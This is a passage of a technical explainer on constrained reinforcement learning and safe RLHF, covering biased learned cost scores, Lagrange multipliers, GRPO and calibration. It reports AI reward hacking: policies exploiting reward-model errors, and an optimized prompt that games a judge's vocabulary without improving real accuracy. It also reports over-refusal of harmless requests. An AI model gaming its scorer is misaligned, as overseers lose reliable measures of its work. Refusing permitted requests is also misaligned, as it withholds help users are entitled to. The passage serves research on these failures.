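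The inequality applies to an exact minimum, but a policy network is trained in small gradient steps. For such steps, Gao and colleagues compare the actual update, which uses the critic's estimates, with an ideal update that uses the true costs. If the step is small enough and the critic's estimate is at or below the true cost for the policy from the ideal update, it is also at or below the true cost for the policy from the actual update. The result therefore assumes some initial underestimation and shows that the update preserves it.

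### Why cost needs the right level

Some errors that are harmless in a reward can lead a policy to exceed a cost limit. Adding 7 to every estimated reward of the delivery robot leaves its best permitted speed at 3, because the same permitted speed still has the highest reward. A constant error in the cost changes the best permitted speed because it changes which speeds appear to be within the limit.

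Suppose the robot's estimated cost is always 0.5 too low, so at speed $x$ it is $x - 0.5$. The Lagrangian becomes

$$L(x, \lambda) = 10x - x^2 - \lambda\,(x - 0.5 - 3),$$

and training settles at a speed of 3.5 with a multiplier of 3. The training log would look excellent. The reported cost is exactly 3, the multiplier is steady and lower than before, and the reward is 22.75 instead of 21. But the true cost is 3.5, which is 17% over the limit.

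Between speeds of 3 and 3.5, the robot is over the true limit, so the multiplier should rise, but it falls. Even a tiny error in the learned cost can have this effect when the true cost is close to the limit, which is where boundary-hugging puts the policy.

The error in this example causes harm only through the multiplier, because a constant offset doesn't change how the estimated cost varies with speed. If the multiplier responded to the measured cost instead, the robot would settle at a speed of 3 with a multiplier of 4, even though the policy still trained on the biased estimate. With an error of scale, such as an estimate that is half the true cost, the multiplier would rise to 8 and the speed would again be 3. Measuring the true cost, where possible, can therefore correct for errors in the overall level of an estimate.

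### What the critics' errors look like

An estimated cost can be too low before any policy is trained against it, or training can make it too low by steering the policy towards the estimate's errors. Only the second is exploitation. In the theoretical paper *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) suggests separating the two by measuring the gap between the estimated and true scores and subtracting the gap that existed at the start, which leaves the part that developed during optimization. The clearest warning sign is an estimated score that improves while the true score gets worse.

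This test is hard to apply to a cost critic because the critic changes along with the policy. If the policy's cost is rising and the critic lags behind, its estimates will also be too low, even if the policy isn't exploiting the critic's errors.

A critic can underestimate costs even without an oscillating multiplier or a replay buffer. Gao and colleagues compared the critics' estimates in CPO and the PID Lagrangian method with true costs, averaged over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. Both critics' estimates were consistently and significantly too low across several environments, even though CPO has no multiplier and learns only from fresh data. The PID result also indicates that damping the multiplier doesn't eliminate the underestimation. Wu and colleagues found that SAC-Lagrangian's critic also estimated costs far too low, but old data alone might explain that result because the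 algorithm is off-policy.

These comparisons establish a bias that we would expect if training exploited the critic's errors, but a critic that is slow to learn could also explain it. Neither study included a policy trained to ignore cost, which would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

Whatever the origin of the low estimates, there is better evidence that they cause violations. Wu and colleagues' algorithm raises each cost estimate according to its uncertainty. When they switched off only this adjustment, violations became much more frequent. On two button-pressing tasks, the policy still hadn't met the limit by the end of training.

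*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) tracked the error in the critics' cost estimates on five navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 10 and ten runs per method. Early in training, the critics underestimated the cost and the policies exceeded the limit both during data collection and in tests. With the paper's own algorithm, the error later shrank to about zero.

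Li, Kooij and Spaan attribute the early error to the rarity of costs. A robot that meets a limit of 10 has at most ten costly steps in every thousand, so its critic has few examples to learn from. They compared different ways of exploring and found little difference on these tasks, so they call underestimation, not exploration, the major bottleneck when costs are rare. Exploitation should get worse as training continues, so an error that is worst at the start looks more like the result of too little data, though it has the same effect on safety while it lasts.

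### Costs imagined by a world model

When a policy trains inside a learned simulator, it can exploit errors in the simulator's predictions of what happens next as well as errors in the learned cost. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a policy's true cost exceeds its simulated cost by at most an amount proportional to the simulator's average error along the paths the policy takes in simulation. So a policy that meets the cost limit in simulation may exceed it in reality. The bound is loosest for policies that go where the simulator is least accurate, and optimization can push a policy there.

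Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, go further and derive an exact formula for the gap. Over $H$ simulated steps, it is

$$J_C - \hat{J}_C = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \big(B_c(t) + \gamma B_V(t)\big).$$

Here $J_C$ is the real cost and $\hat{J}_C$ is the imagined cost. $B_c$ is the average amount by which the predicted cost of the current step is too low. $B_V$ is the average amount by which the future cost from the imagined next state is lower than the future cost from the real next state. Both are averages over the states the real system visits, and errors in opposite directions cancel.

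They compared real and imagined cost over 14 steps in each of 18 runs. In some runs, a team of eight soldiers fought eight opponents in the video game StarCraft, and the cost was the number of soldiers lost. In the others, two networks jointly controlled a simulated HalfCheetah under a speed limit. The imagined cost was too low in 17 of the 18 runs. The exception was a run with almost no real cost.

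In the StarCraft battle with a limit of zero, the imagined cost averaged 0.73, which was 33% below the average real cost of 1.08. For HalfCheetah with a limit of 25, the average shortfall was 35%, but the three runs had shortfalls of 68%, 23% and 4%, so the average isn't very reliable. The comparison also assumes that the real cost is spread evenly over an episode.

The StarCraft error came mostly from predictions of future cost. The model's cost predictions for the current step were off by less than 1% of the real cost, while $B_V$ was positive in all three runs. So the model estimated losses accurately when they happened but predicted that the next step would be safer than it was.

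This study also has the comparison missing from the work on critics. In a further set of StarCraft battles with a limit of 4, Shmueli and Shperberg trained one policy with its multiplier fixed at zero, so that it ignored cost altogether. Its $B_V$ was 0.06 per step, compared with 0.07 for a policy with an ordinary adjustable multiplier. A policy that ignores cost has no reason to look for states where the predicted cost is too low, so most of this error seems to be plain bias. (Some exploitation is still possible, because losing soldiers also makes it harder to win, and a policy trained on imagined reward may favour moves whose dangers the model misses.)

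Bias alone can weaken the multiplier. In the battle with a limit of zero, a multiplier that responded to imagined cost reached 0.22 after 100,000 steps, while one that responded to measured cost reached 0.54. Average losses were 2.49 with the first and 2.05 with the second, a difference within the spread between runs. Both teams won 95% of their battles.

The multipliers clearly differ, but underestimation may not explain the whole difference. The imagined figure was a discounted sum of the remaining cost from sampled points in an episode, which would be smaller than the total for a whole episode even without underestimation.

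### When the cost model misses a hazard completely

Measuring the real cost corrects the multiplier, but the policy still relies on the learned cost to find out which actions are safer. Shmueli and Shperberg give a counterexample with two actions and a cost limit of zero:

| Action | Reward | True cost | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The learned cost is zero for both actions because the training data contained no example of the unsafe event. At any multiplier $\lambda$, the safe action scores $0 - \lambda \times 0 = 0$ and the unsafe one scores $1 - \lambda \times 0 = 1$, so the policy always chooses the unsafe action. Training updates the multiplier using the real cost, so it rises by the same amount after every round. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier reaches 100 after 1,000 rounds, and the policy hasn't changed.

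A severe underestimate would be much less of a problem. If the learned cost of the unsafe action were 0.1 instead of 0, a multiplier above 10 would make the safe action the better choice, and the multiplier would pass 10 in about 100 rounds. The unsafe action needs only a slightly higher learned cost than the safe one for this to work. If the safe action had a learned cost of 0.1 and the unsafe one had a learned cost of 0, raising the multiplier would make the unsafe action look even better.

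The counterexample doesn't depend on noise or selection. The policy would choose the unsafe action even without a search for errors, and averaging several networks wouldn't help if they all had the same gap in their data. Anyone watching the run could at least see that the multiplier keeps growing. If the multiplier were updated using the learned cost instead, it would never change, and the run would appear to meet its limit perfectly.

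The counterexample keeps the learned cost fixed. A robot that continues to collect data would normally record the harm after its first unsafe action, and its cost model could then learn from that record. In Shmueli and Shperberg's HalfCheetah runs with a limit of 25, where the cost predictions were accurate, the multiplier worked as intended. It rose to 0.64 while the cost was over the limit, and the cost fell back below the limit after about 400,000 steps. A cost model for language usually stays fixed while the policy trains, so it can't learn from the harm caused by a hazard it missed.

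### Over-optimization of learned rewards

The strongest evidence of exploitation comes from learned rewards. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained reward models on the preferences of a fixed "gold" reward model, which took the place of human judges. They then optimized language models against the trained reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold reward at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the response probabilities have moved from the original model's, but fell beyond a certain point. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that this happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

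Unlike the critic measurements, this result shows that training exploits errors in the learned reward model. The model stays fixed during optimization, so a growing gap between its score and the true score must come from the changing policy. The learned score, which training maximizes, also keeps improving while the true score declines.

Best-of-n sampling is also the closest real counterpart to the example with ten candidates. Its KL divergence from the original model is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, a bound that Wahi takes from a 2025 paper by Beirami and colleagues. The bound is 1.4 for ten candidates and 3.6 for a hundred, so even a small divergence allows a lot of selection.

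Aouad and colleagues studied how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the models that learn from it have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed up to 300,000 comparisons. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}.$$

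The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results and held across different model sizes, noise levels and optimization methods. They conclude that optimizing a learned reward resembles using noisy comparisons to pick the largest of many normally distributed numbers.

Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimization adds no true reward and risks exploiting errors. Extra data raises the achievable gain very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ but raises the gain by only about 41%. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimization, but each further round helps less.

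These results don't automatically apply to learned costs, which are compared with a limit as well as used to rank responses. Wahi points out that a reward model with a constant offset still ranks every response correctly, so best-of-n sampling against it can't systematically lower the true reward. In the speed example, a constant offset alone put the robot 17% over its limit. A cost model that underestimates the cost near the limit can therefore cause violations even when training doesn't exploit its errors.

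Keeping the policy close to the original model doesn't reliably prevent exploitation either. Wahi notes that a small change can be enough if the original model is already close to behaviour that the scorer overrates. In Wahi's earlier work, an automatic search revised the prompt for a language model that looked for defects, while a second model judged its explanations. One revision made the explanations use the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision at identifying defects didn't change.

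## Biased cost scores in language-model fine-tuning

In the speed example, a cost estimate that was always 0.5 too low put the robot 17% over its limit while the training log looked perfect. The same error can occur in language-model fine-tuning, because nobody counts the actual harm during training. The amount of harm the limit allows therefore depends on the average level of the cost model's scores.

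### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

In 2023, Dai and colleagues ran three successive rounds of Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter instruction-following model. In each round, they collected new responses from the latest model, paid annotators to label them, and trained a new reward model and a new cost model. From the second round on, researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers and added the prompts that succeeded to the prompt set.

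With $\hat J_C$ for the moving average of the cost scores and $d$ for the limit, their multiplier update is

$$\ln \lambda \leftarrow \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\hat J_C - d).$$

The multiplier also appears on the right-hand side of its update, so it changes slowly when it is small. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and an average score 5 above the limit, one update raises a multiplier of 1 by about 0.05, but a multiplier of 0.1 by only 0.0005. A multiplier that has dropped during a safe stretch would therefore respond slowly to new violations. Dai and colleagues started the multiplier at 1, 0.5 and 1 in the three rounds and raised $\alpha$ to 0.04 after the first.

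At the start, the responses were split almost evenly between cost scores above zero (unsafe) and below zero. The first round lowered the costs, and the second left fewer unsafe responses. The third mostly raised the reward, while most responses still scored below zero. Within a round, the multiplier shrank once the average cost met the limit. Dai and colleagues say this kept the training from sacrificing helpfulness for more safety than the limit required.

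Annotators marked 53.08% of Alpaca's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. When human raters compared the two models' responses directly, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness, which correspond to expected win rates of about 89% and 80%.

Those figures measure the whole procedure, including the new prompts and new annotations. The comparison with fixed weights is better evidence about the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues trained models on the reward minus a constant times the cost, with constants of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and GPT-4 judged the results against Alpaca. Constants of 5 and above, or 0.5 and below, improved one quality but worsened the other. Constants of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier. In theory, some fixed weight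 should match the multiplier, so the sweep may have been too coarse to find it. Changing the weight during training may also help in its own right.

### Do comparisons distort the zero point?

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that comparisons between harmless answers can push some of their scores above zero, the border between safe and unsafe.

The paper illustrates this with a small calculation. A prompt with $K$ responses has $K(K-1)/2$ pairs but only $K$ safety labels. Suppose a very safe response has a score of −0.9, and annotators find another safe response slightly more harmful. If $N$ comparisons push the latter's score $C$ up and $K$ labels push it down, the loss is

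$$-N \log \sigma(C + 0.9) - K \log \sigma(-C).$$

Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\frac{N}{K} = \sigma(C)\,\big(1 + e^{\,C + 0.9}\big).$$

At $C = 0.1$ the right-hand side is about 2. Five responses make ten pairs, so $N/K = 2$, and the answer gets a positive score even though it is labeled "safe".

This way of counting doesn't match the loss published by Dai and colleagues, in which every comparison adds a label term for each of its two responses. The number of labels therefore grows with the number of comparisons. With $N/K = 1$, the solution is $C = -0.45$, halfway between the other score and zero. The comparisons still pull the safe answer towards the border, but not across it.

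The measurements are more worrying than the calculation. On 1,000 test examples from the Safe RLHF data, the original cost model classified all 534 unsafe responses and 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe. Its accuracy was 58%, whereas Dai and colleagues report 86% for a cost model trained on all three rounds. A shifted zero point would produce this pattern of errors, but so would a wrong cutoff or a different version of the model. Such a severe bias is also hard to reconcile with the training results, since a policy that treats nearly every harmless answer as harmful should become evasive, and human raters found the final model much more helpful than Alpaca.

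Alarming words also seem to raise the scores. One response told a novelist that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith. The original cost model classified this response as unsafe.

The proposed replacement is a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model that learns only from safe and unsafe labels and outputs a probability of harm. For their fine-tuning experiments, the researchers trained its top six layers on 2,500 labelled prompt–response pairs. In a separate test, they trained it on the Safe RLHF data, and it correctly classified 444 of 466 safe responses and 526 of 534 unsafe ones. Training without comparisons may explain the improvement, but the new model also started from a newer language model.

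Dai and colleagues had also tried using a safety classifier as the source of the cost, but it reduced harm far less than their combined loss. Both results could be right, because classification accuracy depends on where the scores lie relative to the border, while a policy learns from score differences between responses, including two unsafe ones. Comparisons may improve those differences even if they make the border somewhat less accurate.

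### A fixed penalty instead of a multiplier

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also replaces the multiplier. Its objective is

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(0,\ J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

with a constant $\lambda$. Unlike the Lagrangian, this expression gives no bonus for staying below the limit. For the delivery robot with a limit of 3, any weight of 4 or more puts the best speed at exactly 3, so the policy still ends up at the limit. With a weight of 3, which is below the slope of the reward, the robot would drive at 3.5.

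The paper proves that a weight of at least $R_{\max}/\delta$ keeps the violation at or below $\delta$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the reward. The proof assumes that the best permitted policy earns at least zero. If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the weight has to be twice as large. For the robot, with $R_{\max} = 25$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula gives a weight of 250, although 4 is enough. In practice, the researchers choose a moderate weight by trial instead of using the formula.

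The choice of weight matters more than the theory suggests. With a weight of 30, all responses had scores in the safe region, but many became much less helpful. When the researchers varied the weight between 3 and 10 during training, many responses to jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training, stayed unsafe.

To separate the two changes, they trained a policy with each combination of cost model and objective. Human reviewers judged the responses:

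| Cost model | Objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The penalty alone adds 6 percentage points of safety and the classifier alone adds 11, yet together they add almost 30. One possible reason is that the new scores lie between 0 and 1, so a violation gets a much smaller number than before and a multiplier with its old step size would hardly move. If so, a well-tuned multiplier could do better than the third row shows. The same team also wrote the evaluation prompts and the classifier's training data, which favours the new method. In a larger comparison on 1,172 prompts, human raters preferred the new method's responses to Safe RLHF's by a smaller margin, with win rates of 54% for helpfulness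 and 59% for harmlessness.

*Position* (2025) argues the opposite for deep learning in general. In its example, which had a target of 70%, every fixed weight in a sweep either violated the constraint or satisfied it by more than needed and lost accuracy. A multiplier reached the target for a broad range of step sizes. The fixed weights multiplied the whole cost, however, so the experiment doesn't test a penalty that switches off at the limit.

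### The rate that a biased score enforces

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, works out what happens when the scores have the wrong average. The policy is Qwen3-VL-2B, a two-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. At most 10% of responses to harmful prompts may give real help, and at most 10% of responses to harmless prompts may be refusals. Each limit has its own multiplier.

The scores come from a frozen Qwen3.5-4B that was not trained for this task. It reads the request and the response and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the response declines the request. The score is the probability it assigns to "yes". These scores rank responses well, since a harmful response gets a higher harm score than a harmless one 84% to 90% of the time. But on a set of harmless prompts where a judge model classified 2% of responses as refusals, the average refusal score was 0.18.

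Let $h$ be the true rate, $\hat h$ the average score, and $b = \hat h - h$ the mean bias. After every step, the multiplier changes according to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\lambda + \eta\,(\hat h - \varepsilon),\ 0,\ \lambda_{\max}\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the limit and $\lambda_{\max}$ is a cap. A multiplier between zero and the cap can stay still only if $\hat h = \varepsilon$. Substituting $\hat h = h + b$ gives

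$$h = \varepsilon - b.$$

So the training enforces a true rate of $\varepsilon - b$ instead of $\varepsilon$. The delivery robot follows the same rule, because a bias of −0.5 turned its limit of 3 into 3.5. For a limit of 10%, different biases have these effects:

| Bias $b$ | True rate enforced | Behaviour of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Settles, and the limit holds |
| +0.05 | 5% | Settles, but the policy is stricter than intended |
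| +0.16 | −6% | Can't succeed, so it climbs to the cap |
| −0.05 | 15% | Settles, but the true rate is over the limit |
| −0.30 | 40% | Stays at zero if the true rate is already below 40% |

If the multiplier reaches its cap, $\lambda_{\max}$, the outcome depends on that value, which the designer may have picked without much thought. If the multiplier falls to zero, the cost limit has no effect. Damping the multiplier or updating it optimistically, as Li and colleagues do, would only bring it to the same wrong value more smoothly.

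The rule also applies to a multiplier calculated in advance. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) calculate one from a small set of prompts and use it to choose among the sampled responses of an unchanged language model. If the multiplier is positive, complementary slackness implies that the best policy's average learned cost is exactly at the limit, so any bias in the cost model carries over in full to its true average cost.

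Han's run with raw scores behaved as the rule predicts. With a true refusal rate of 2% and a bias of 0.16, the average score exceeds the limit by 0.08. At a step size of 0.5, this should raise the refusal multiplier by 3.2 over the 80 training steps, and the multiplier ended at 2.8. Training kept increasing the penalty for refusals even though the policy was refusing hardly any harmless requests. This probably made the policy less likely to refuse harmful requests too, and the limit on harm had little effect.

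### How GRPO cancels the multiplier

Han's experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and computes a reward for each. A response's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It needs no critic because it computes advantages from the group's rewards.

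The division causes a problem. On a harmful prompt, the basic reward is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the harm score. Subtracting the penalty $\lambda p$ gives

$$r = 1 - (1 + \lambda)\,p.$$

The difference between a response's reward and the group's average is $-(1+\lambda)(p - \bar p)$, and the group's standard deviation is $(1+\lambda)\,\text{std}(p)$. The advantage is therefore

$$A = \frac{-(1+\lambda)(p - \bar p)}{(1+\lambda)\,\text{std}(p)} = -\frac{p - \bar p}{\text{std}(p)}.$$

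The factor $1 + \lambda$ cancels, so the multiplier has no influence on how the policy learns from harmful prompts. For a group of four responses, the advantages are:

| Harm score | With division, $\lambda = 0$ | With division, $\lambda = 4$ | Without division, $\lambda = 0$ | Without division, $\lambda = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
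| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −1.60 | −1.60 | −0.3 | −1.5 |

The cancellation is exact here because the reward and the penalty depend on the same score. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, had already analysed the general case, in which reward and cost are different quantities. If training adds them up before dividing, each multiplier $\lambda_k$ acts as if it were

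$$\tilde\lambda_k = \lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_S},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of that cost within the group and $\sigma_S$ that of the weighted sum. Suppose reward and cost have equal weights, but the reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the cost only 0.1. The reward then counts five times as much as the cost. Changing one multiplier also changes $\sigma_S$, and with it the effective weights of everything else.

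To fix this, they standardize the reward and each cost separately before applying the weights. The multiplier is then no longer the penalty per unit of the original cost, because standardizing changes the units, but raising it does increase the weight on its constraint.

Girgis and colleagues tested this with costs that a program can check exactly, so their scores were unbiased. In a small grid world with lava tiles and a battery, adding before dividing drove both violation rates almost to zero, although the limits allowed 1%. With separate standardization, the policy used more of the permitted rate, and training varied less between seeds.

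On a driving benchmark, the distortion instead made a constraint too weak. A three-billion-parameter model had to keep the car on the drivable area in 99% of scenes. Under the summed version, the multiplier for this constraint rose almost to its maximum, but the model complied in only 88.7% of real scenes. Separate standardization raised this to 92.8%, still short of the target, and the car made less progress along its route. PPO-Lagrangian, which uses a critic, scored slightly lower overall on real scenes and slightly higher on synthetic ones.

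They also trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to solve school maths problems in few words, with correctness as a constraint. In the largest model, separate standardization raised the share of correct answers from 73% to 89%, the same as with PPO-Lagrangian.

### Calibrating the scores

Separate standardization stops the multiplier from cancelling but leaves the scores biased. To correct the bias, Han has a judge model, Qwen3.8-Max, label responses from an earlier run without limits. Han uses these labels to build a map from scores to rates that never reverses the order of two scores. About 200 labels per question were enough to reduce the bias to about 0.01.

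A constant correction would work for refusals, where the bias stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 throughout a run, but not for harm. The harm score was 0.24 too low early on, even though it averaged close to the true rate over the whole run. Han therefore collects the labelled responses over a whole run instead of only from the starting model.

The map applies only to the penalty and to the average used to update the multiplier. The basic reward keeps the raw scores because the map has flat stretches that give different responses the same score, and GRPO learns nothing from responses with equal rewards. In one test, also applying the map to the basic reward raised the harm rate from 5.7% to 7.0%.

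The main test used 1,037 adversarial prompts that were not part of training, many with the harmful request hidden in an image. The table shows the share of harmful responses, averaged over three training runs:

| How GRPO scales the advantages | No limits | Raw scores | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the summed reward (standard) | 8.9% | not reported | 10.2% |
| No division | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |
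| Standardizes reward and cost separately | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |

Without limits there is no cost to standardize, so the bottom row is the same algorithm as the top one. Calibration did not help while the division was cancelling the multiplier, which rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without reducing harm. Separate standardization with raw scores helped only a little. Using both repairs together led to less harm than standard GRPO in all three runs, and also did better on a separate set of image-based attacks (12.8% compared with 28.9%).

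Adjusting the limits by hand was less effective than calibrating the scores. Since the refusal score was 0.16 too high, raising the refusal limit from 0.10 to 0.26 should cancel the bias. In a single run without division, this gave a harm rate of 9.5%, compared with 12.7% for raw scores and 7.1% for calibrated ones. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the harm score, which the higher refusal limit doesn't correct.

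The same judge labelled the responses for calibration and measured the final harm rates, which could favour the calibrated policy, but Han's checks make it unlikely that this explains the improvement. In the version without division, a map based on labels from a Llama model gave a harm rate of 6.6% instead of 6.1%. A judge that also saw the images found more harm overall but the same ordering. One person labelled 200 responses without seeing the judges' verdicts and agreed closely with the main judge.

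It is less clear whether the policy reached the rate the rule predicts. Standard GRPO already had a harm rate under 10% on the test prompts, but the limit applies to the 120 harmful training prompts, which Han chose because the original model answered them harmfully sometimes but not always. In the one calibrated run with a judge label for every training response, the harm rate over the last 20 steps was 3.2%, far below the limit. The multiplier must still have been falling when training stopped, so the low harm rate may partly be a temporary overcorrection caused by the multiplier's lag. In a longer run, the rate might drift back towards 10%.

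### Distorting the scores without changing their order

If the average level of the scores determines how the multiplier behaves, changing that level should change the outcome even when the ranking stays the same. Han tested this with scores from Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. Han raised every probability to the same power, which changes the average but preserves the ranking, and used the changed scores only in the penalty and the multiplier's update.

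| Change to the scores | A score of 0.2 becomes | Harm multiplier at the end (one run) | Harm rate (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 0.3 | 0.62 | 10, the cap | 7.1% |
| None | 0.2 | 1.42 | 7.5% |
| Calibration map | varies | 1.84 | 5.8% |
| Power of 3 | 0.008 | 0 | 12.2% |

The multiplier ended in the predicted state in all three runs of each kind. With the deflated scores, the limit stopped having any effect, and the harm rate was no lower than the 11.0% of runs without limits. The inflated scores appear harmless in the table only because the cap happened to be 10 for both multipliers, and a different cap could have changed the result.

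This is strong evidence for the rule, since the ranking of the responses and everything else in the training stayed the same. It also shows that a scorer's ranking accuracy, which developers usually report, is a poor measure of how well the scorer works in a limit.

With unmodified Jev scores, Han also tried limits of 20%, 10% and 5% in one run each, and the harm rates were 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. After 80 steps under the 5% limit, the average score was still 0.09 and the multiplier was still rising. The effect of the 10% limit varied between runs, lowering the harm rate by 5.7 percentage points in one, 4.6 in another and only 0.2 in a third.

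The fixed weights in this study help test the case for fixed penalties. A harm weight of 2, the highest value the multiplier reached under the 10% limit, gave a harm rate of 8.1%, about the same as the limit itself. A weight of 1.42, where the multiplier ended, gave 12.0%, so the final multiplier of a successful run isn't necessarily a good fixed weight. A weight of 2 worked less well with the uncalibrated Qwen scores, giving 9.7%. These weights multiplied the whole cost, as in the Lagrangian, so a penalty that switches off at the limit might behave differently.

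Capping the multiplier is common when training is unstable. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended Safe RLHF to models that read images and found that training was highly unstable and failures were hard to diagnose. Unrestricted multiplier updates could make the model collapse, so they bounded the multiplier. They report improvements of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. A cap protects the model from a runaway multiplier, but it can hide why the multiplier grew. If the cost scores are too high on average, the multiplier will stay at the cap whatever the limit is. Comparing the scores with a few hundred labels before training would reveal this bias.

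### Over-refusal

A harm score that overestimates harm makes the policy stricter than the designer intended. The easiest way for a language model to lower its harm score is to refuse, so this bias often leads to *over-refusal*, where the model turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

A low harm rate alone is easy to achieve. Han instructed the original model to decline harmful requests, without any training, and the harm rate fell from 17.1% to 5.0%, almost as low as the best trained policy's. But the model then refused 25 of 100 harmless queries that look risky. The policy trained with calibrated scores refused 4 of these on average, compared with 1.3 under standard GRPO, so its extra safety came with slightly more refusals on this set. The calibrated policy refused 1% to 2% of a broader pool of 400 harmless queries.

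Cost models, like safety filters, can mistake harmless prompts for harmful ones when they contain alarming words. The XSTest benchmark has 250 harmless prompts of this kind and 200 harmful prompts. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that the original Safe RLHF cost model handled only 18 of the harmless prompts correctly, compared with 225 for the paper's new classifier and 221 for human judges. The new classifier is also biased, because its labelling rule counts any information with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. Some legitimate answers therefore count as harmful by design.

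More detailed labels may reduce how often safe responses are wrongly flagged. Ji and colleagues tested filters that check responses for harm. An existing filter, Llama Guard, wrongly flagged 71% of the safe examples. Their own filter wrongly flagged 47% when it was trained on safe and unsafe labels, and 20% when the labels also distinguished minor, moderate and severe harm.

A separate limit on refusals, like Han's, addresses over-refusal directly but adds another score that can be biased. In Han's runs with raw scores, the refusal score undermined the limit on harm.

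### Limits as protection against over-optimization

Han's measurements suggest that the bias in the scores was mostly present from the start. If training had exploited the harm score, the score should have underestimated harm more as training went on, but the underestimation fell well below its initial 0.24. However, the runs lasted only 80 steps, and exploitation may take longer.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) found that the true reward eventually falls if training pushes a learned reward too far. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses constraints to prevent this when training against several reward models at once. Each model measures a different aspect of quality and is a useful guide only up to some threshold. The constraints keep each learned reward from passing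 its threshold, and the multipliers set the weights between the rewards. Boundary-hugging is an advantage here because the policy should stop at the threshold.

The thresholds are hard to find. Moskovitz and colleagues show that each threshold depends on how strongly the reward models are correlated, so measuring it in isolation is unreliable. They also propose a way to search for the thresholds during a single training run.

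*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated the method with a single learned reward model. To locate the threshold, the researchers first trained policies to maximize the learned reward without restraint and compared the results with a "gold" model that stood in for the truth. Outside an experiment, this step would require human judgements. They also had to replace the smooth function that kept the original method's multipliers between −1 and 1 with simple clipping, which let the multipliers react faster. The smooth function flattens near those limits, so the multipliers had stayed high for too long after the policy met the constraints.

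These methods limit a learned reward, where the danger is going too far. They don't correct a cost score that underestimates harm.

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Dai, Girgis, Han and their colleagues trained policies with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which adds a statistical safety test after training, used models with 1.5 to 3 billion. Han's single experiment with an 8-billion-parameter policy suggests that bias can matter more once a model is already fairly safe. That policy met the limits before training, so the calibrated multipliers correctly stayed inactive. Training with raw scores raised the harm rate from 3.7% to 4.7%.

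Most of the research groups are at universities. Gao, Schulman and Hilton worked at OpenAI, but their study measures over-optimization and doesn't use multipliers. One co-author of the paper by Moskovitz and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind. None of these papers describes how a leading AI company trains its released models, so they don't show whether any such company uses multipliers of this kind.

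## Margins, ensembles and pessimistic cost estimates

A policy at the cost limit exceeds it whenever the learned cost is even slightly too low. If designers can't remove the error, they can keep the policy within the estimated limit by some margin. The margin usually reduces reward, so it should be no larger than necessary, and ideally largest where the estimate is least reliable.

### The price of a fixed margin

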